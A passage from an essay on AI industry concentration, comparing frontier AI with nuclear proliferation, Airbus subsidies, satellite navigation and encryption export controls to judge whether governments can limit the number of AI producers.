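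Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, counted the countries that had overcome this obstacle. From public sources, they identified 241 enrichment or reprocessing plants built in 31 countries between 1939 and 2012, each confirmed by at least two independent sources. Only ten of those countries built nuclear weapons. South Africa later gave its weapons up, leaving the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

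The figure of 31 rests on a loose standard, because one small plant is enough to qualify and 40% of the plants were only laboratory-sized. But Japan, Brazil and the Netherlands have run commercial plants and have no nuclear weapons, while North Korea made the material for its weapons without a plant of that size. Japan could more easily afford nuclear weapons than North Korea, so cost does not decide which states have them.

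A bomb did not always look expensive, either. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, India's prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, opposed an Indian bomb partly because of its estimated cost of $42–84 million. Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic energy commission, claimed that 50 bombs would cost less than $21 million, but his figure left out the reactors and plants needed to make the material. Even $84 million was a small fraction of the cost of developing an airliner a decade later.

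### Why states build the bomb

*Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan, 1996), the source of those Indian estimates, gives three explanations. In the security model, a state builds the bomb when it faces a military threat it cannot meet any other way. Each new nuclear power then threatens its own rivals, so the Soviet Union followed the United States, India followed China and Pakistan followed India. A state can instead rely on a nuclear-armed ally for protection, which may be why Japan and the Netherlands never needed a bomb.

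The domestic politics model focuses on people inside a country who gain from a weapons programme, such as scientists, military officers and politicians looking for votes. India fits this model better than the first. American intelligence estimated in 1965 that India could test a weapon within one to three years, but India waited until 1974. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi told the defence minister about the test only ten days beforehand. Her government was very unpopular at the time, and public support for her rose by a third in the month after the test. Sagan admits there is no firm evidence of her reasons.

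In the norms model, a bomb is a symbol of a modern state, much like a national airline. Norms can also discourage states from having nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has done this since 1970 by making it respectable not to have them. But Sagan thinks such norms could not have developed without the support of the most powerful states, which believed the norms served their interests.

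Sagan concludes that each model explains some cases well and others poorly. A later reply, *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, argues that security concerns underlie the other two motives. None of the three motives is commercial, which matters more to the question of concentration than this disagreement does. The closest to an exception is South Africa, where scientists said the programme began as a way to make explosives for mining. The country tested a scale model without nuclear material in May 1974, more than a year before the Cuban intervention in Angola that South Africa's president later gave as a reason for the bomb.

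Without political motives there would probably be no nuclear-armed states, since nobody can sell a bomb to ordinary customers. But similar motives have kept the number well below 31. Many governments would like to be the only nuclear power in their region, but would rather have no bomb than see their neighbours get one too. The treaty lets them hold back together, and inspections give them some warning if a neighbour cheats. Countries that accept inspections get help with nuclear power in return. Suppliers had further influence because 27 of the 31 countries had foreign help with at least one plant.

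Domestic politics can also reduce the number of nuclear-armed states. F. W. de Klerk asked for a report on dismantling South Africa's six bombs in September 1989, before the Berlin Wall fell. The government later burned the programme's records. Sagan takes this as a sign that the government feared leaving the weapons to the African National Congress, which was likely to come to power.

The means to make a nuclear bomb may now spread because countries want a secure supply of enriched uranium. Russia has more than 40% of the world's enrichment capacity, and after it invaded Ukraine, the United States passed a law banning imports of Russian enriched uranium from 2028. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, reports that countries are considering building their own enrichment plants in case supplies fail. Those plants would make fuel for generating electricity, but they would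 also bring their owners closer to a weapon.

### Airbus and the cost of a second maker

Airliners have customers, so economics alone could explain how many companies make them. As with frontier models, a maker has to spend heavily before its first sale. Each plane also costs less to build than the last because the maker improves with practice. In the early 1970s two American companies, Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas, introduced similar three-engined jets. Both lost money, and Lockheed stopped making airliners.

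Before Airbus, European manufacturers had built only 13% of large passenger aircraft, according to American Compass' *How European bureaucrats built the business that beat Boeing*. In 1967 the French, British and German governments agreed to pay the entire cost of developing a joint airliner, according to Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off*. They wanted to protect jobs and avoid depending on American manufacturers, and no private investors were ready to fund a direct competitor to Boeing. Airbus first made an operating profit in 1990, 20 years after its launch. By 2018 it had received more than $22 billion in launch aid, which it was supposed to repay from sales, according to American Compass (2023), a think tank that favours this kind of industrial policy.

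Baldwin and Krugman (1988), in *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft*, estimated who gained and lost from the first Airbus, the A300. They treated it and Boeing's 767 as the same product and assumed that each cost $1.5 billion to develop. Production cost fell by 0.2% for every 1% rise in the number of planes a company had built, or about 13% for every doubling. Each company chose its output taking the other's as given, as in the Cournot model behind the entry formula. Baldwin and Krugman adjusted the model to match the price and market shares of 1984, then removed Airbus and ran it again.

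A plane cost $50 million in 1984, but Boeing would have charged $69 million without Airbus, its only close competitor. The table shows the effect of the A300 in billions of 1974 dollars, using a discount rate of 5% a year and assuming that airlines that could not buy an A300 would have waited for the 767.

| | Airlines and passengers | Taxpayers or Boeing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | +1.43 | −1.47 | −0.04 |
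| United States | +2.30 | −5.28 | −2.98 |
| Rest of the world | +1.81 | 0 | +1.81 |
| World | +5.54 | −6.75 | −1.21 |

The governments had lent money that Airbus had to repay only if it earned enough, so Baldwin and Krugman inferred the $1.47 billion subsidy from how far the A300 fell short of a 5% return. Boeing had suggested a subsidy of $10–12 billion. Europe's net gain or loss is close to zero and depends heavily on how airlines respond to prices. If airlines were less sensitive to price than in the main estimate, the estimated subsidy would fall to $0.3 billion and Europe would clearly gain.

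Two economists published comments with the study. Richard Harris objected that it treated Boeing as unsubsidised, although military contracts probably helped the company pay for research. Catherine Mann pointed out that McDonnell Douglas might have entered the market if Airbus had not. In that case, Airbus replaced an American producer instead of increasing the number of producers.

In a 1995 study, Damien Neven and Paul Seabright also simulated competition between Airbus and Boeing. Seabright, in *National and European Champions*, recalls that they expected governments to earn a comfortable return on Airbus, mostly at the expense of Boeing's profits. Buyers would gain little from lower prices, because Airbus weakened McDonnell Douglas and divided production among more companies, which raised the cost of each plane. Seabright thought that the return had been confirmed by 2005, but that such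 a subsidy war leaves the world as a whole worse off.

The two studies disagree about how Airbus affected the number of producers. Baldwin and Krugman thought the market might support only one maker of such planes without government help, in which case Airbus raised the number to two. Seabright doubts that the American authorities would have let Boeing buy McDonnell Douglas if Airbus had not existed, so without European money there might have been two American makers instead of one American and one European. The entry formula gives a similar result for a subsidy to a single national champion.

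Airbus also shows how hard it is to tell whether a government is seeking independence or a good return. If Neven and Seabright were right about the return, a government interested only in income could have funded Airbus. But it would have needed unusual patience, and private investors, who also wanted income, had stayed away. The political motive therefore probably helped, at least by keeping governments committed through 20 years of losses.

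Seabright thinks aerospace was especially suited to such commitment. Airlines' needs are fairly simple. They want a plane that carries a given number of people a given distance at the lowest cost, and a company can build one largely by spending money. Governments are less suited to industries that depend on flexibility, because politicians find it hard to close a failed project. *Works in Progress* gives most of the credit for Airbus's success to its attention to customers. European governments had also paid for Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which never earned back its cost.

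### Four navigation systems instead of one

The American government owns the Global Positioning System (GPS) and for years deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. It stopped doing so in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility was enough to make others build their own systems. China developed BeiDou, Russia restored its GLONASS network and the Europeans paid for Galileo, together spending tens of billions of dollars.

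Demand does not easily explain why there are four global satellite navigation systems. GPS is free to use, so a company with its own satellites would struggle to charge for the same basic service. Russia and China had an obvious military reason not to depend on an American signal. Europe's decision to build Galileo is stronger evidence of a political motive, because its governments were mostly American allies and GPS already worked there. Galileo also brought contracts to Europe's space industry, but governments could have given that industry other work.

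American control of GPS therefore led to more producers of satellite navigation. It also left users less dependent on any one government, since a receiver can use several systems at once. The United States did not have to switch GPS off for this to happen. By contrast, the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models did cut off access, including for allies.

### Encryption that anyone could copy

In the 1990s the American government classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, because it didn't want adversaries to communicate in secret. The restrictions failed. Researchers published the methods in academic papers, programmers put them into open-source software, and American companies lobbied for permission to sell abroad. By 2000 the government had removed most of the restrictions.

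Copying and lobbying both helped loosen US export controls on encryption, and they reinforced each other. Once foreigners could get good encryption elsewhere, the controls cost American companies sales while protecting few secrets. Nvidia makes a similar argument about Huawei, but its case is weaker because chip factories are much harder to copy than software.

### What decided the results

The table compares the older technologies with frontier AI on four conditions that seem to have decided the outcomes.

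| | Scarce physical input | Easy to copy | State that bears losses | Enforceable agreement | Producers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium or plutonium | No | Yes | Yes, with inspections | Nine states, of many that could |
| Large airliners | No single one | No | Yes | Only rules on subsidies | One added or moved to Europe |
| Satellite navigation | Satellites and rockets | No | Yes | No | Four systems |
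| Encryption | None | Yes | Not needed | No | Many, despite controls |
| Frontier AI | Advanced chips | Finished models, if published or stolen | Some, mostly below the frontier | No | A few companies, mostly in two countries |

A government that wants to keep a technology in few hands is more likely to succeed if the technology needs a scarce input, which the government can withhold and inspectors can look for. An enforceable agreement also helps, because each country can hold back without fearing that its neighbours won't. The government is less likely to succeed if the technology is easy to copy. When another state is willing to lose money to be independent, the number of producers tends to rise, unless the company that state backs drives out a foreign one.

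Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium. They are a better point of control in two ways. Far fewer than 31 countries can make them, and a frontier developer remains dependent on its suppliers because it needs more computing power every year, whereas a state that wants a small arsenal needs only a limited amount of material. But chips are much harder to track. Fuhrmann and Tkach could list every known enrichment and reprocessing plant over 73 years, while Nvidia alone makes millions of AI chips a year, and most buyers want them for ordinary business.

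AI falls between nuclear weapons and encryption in how easily it can be copied. Once a model's weights are on the internet, a government cannot recall them, just as it could not recall an encryption program. But a large model, unlike an encryption program, won't run on an ordinary computer, and having a copy doesn't provide the chips and researchers needed to train the next model. Controls on the spread of a published model are therefore likely to fail, as they did with encryption, but controls on training could still work.

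Supporting a frontier developer would cost a state much more than supporting Airbus did. The American hyperscalers invest about as much in ten days in 2026 as Airbus had received in total launch aid by 2018, without adjusting for inflation. An even bigger problem is that an AI developer has less time to find customers. Airlines received the first A300s in 1974 but did not take large numbers until 1979. Airbus could wait because a successful airliner design sells for about 20 years. The price of a given AI capability has been falling so fast that a laboratory's model would be worth almost nothing after a five-year wait.

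No agreement on AI resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The accord Trump signed with company heads in September 2026 has no legal force and doesn't bind foreign governments. Large data centres are easy to see from space, so inspectors could probably find most of them, but they would also need to know what the chips were computing. An agreement would have to offer something to countries that limited their own AI development, as the nuclear treaty offers help with power reactors. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiated guarantees of access to frontier models, which could serve that purpose if countries trusted them.

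### Where the comparison fails

The largest difference is that private companies lead in AI. Hogarth observed in 2018 that governments had quickly become the main actors in nuclear technology and oil, while the big technology companies had more expertise in machine learning than any state. That is still broadly true. Without political motives, no state would have nuclear weapons, but several frontier AI laboratories would still exist because customers and investors pay for them. The history of nuclear weapons is therefore a poor guide to how many AI producers there will be, though it is more useful for judging whether governments can agree to limit what those producers do.

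Private ownership may also make promises of access less believable. Woodward and Rogoyski think the problem is worse for AI than for GPS, because an AI company has duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to its home government. This argument is only partly convincing. Creditors could close a bankrupt company's service, which was never a danger with GPS, but shareholders usually want more customers, and it was the government that cut foreigners off in June.

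A country that depends on foreign AI companies has less to bargain with than an oil producer had. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) compare today's sales of "sovereign" AI with the agreements that Western oil companies made in the Middle East. They note that AI companies present themselves as bringing a resource to the country, whereas the oil companies came to extract one. Middle Eastern governments could eventually nationalise the wells, but a government that seized an American-run data centre would own the chips inside it without being able to make new ones.

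The older technologies also had a standard that a newcomer could reach and keep. South Africa's planners thought six bombs were worth having against a superpower with thousands, and a navigation system that locates a ship as accurately as GPS can fully replace it. A frontier AI developer has to keep matching competitors who improve every few months. Political motives are therefore less likely to add a producer at the frontier than Airbus and Galileo suggest. They are more likely to support one a few months behind, if its government and enough of its customers will accept a slightly worse model because foreigners cannot switch it off.
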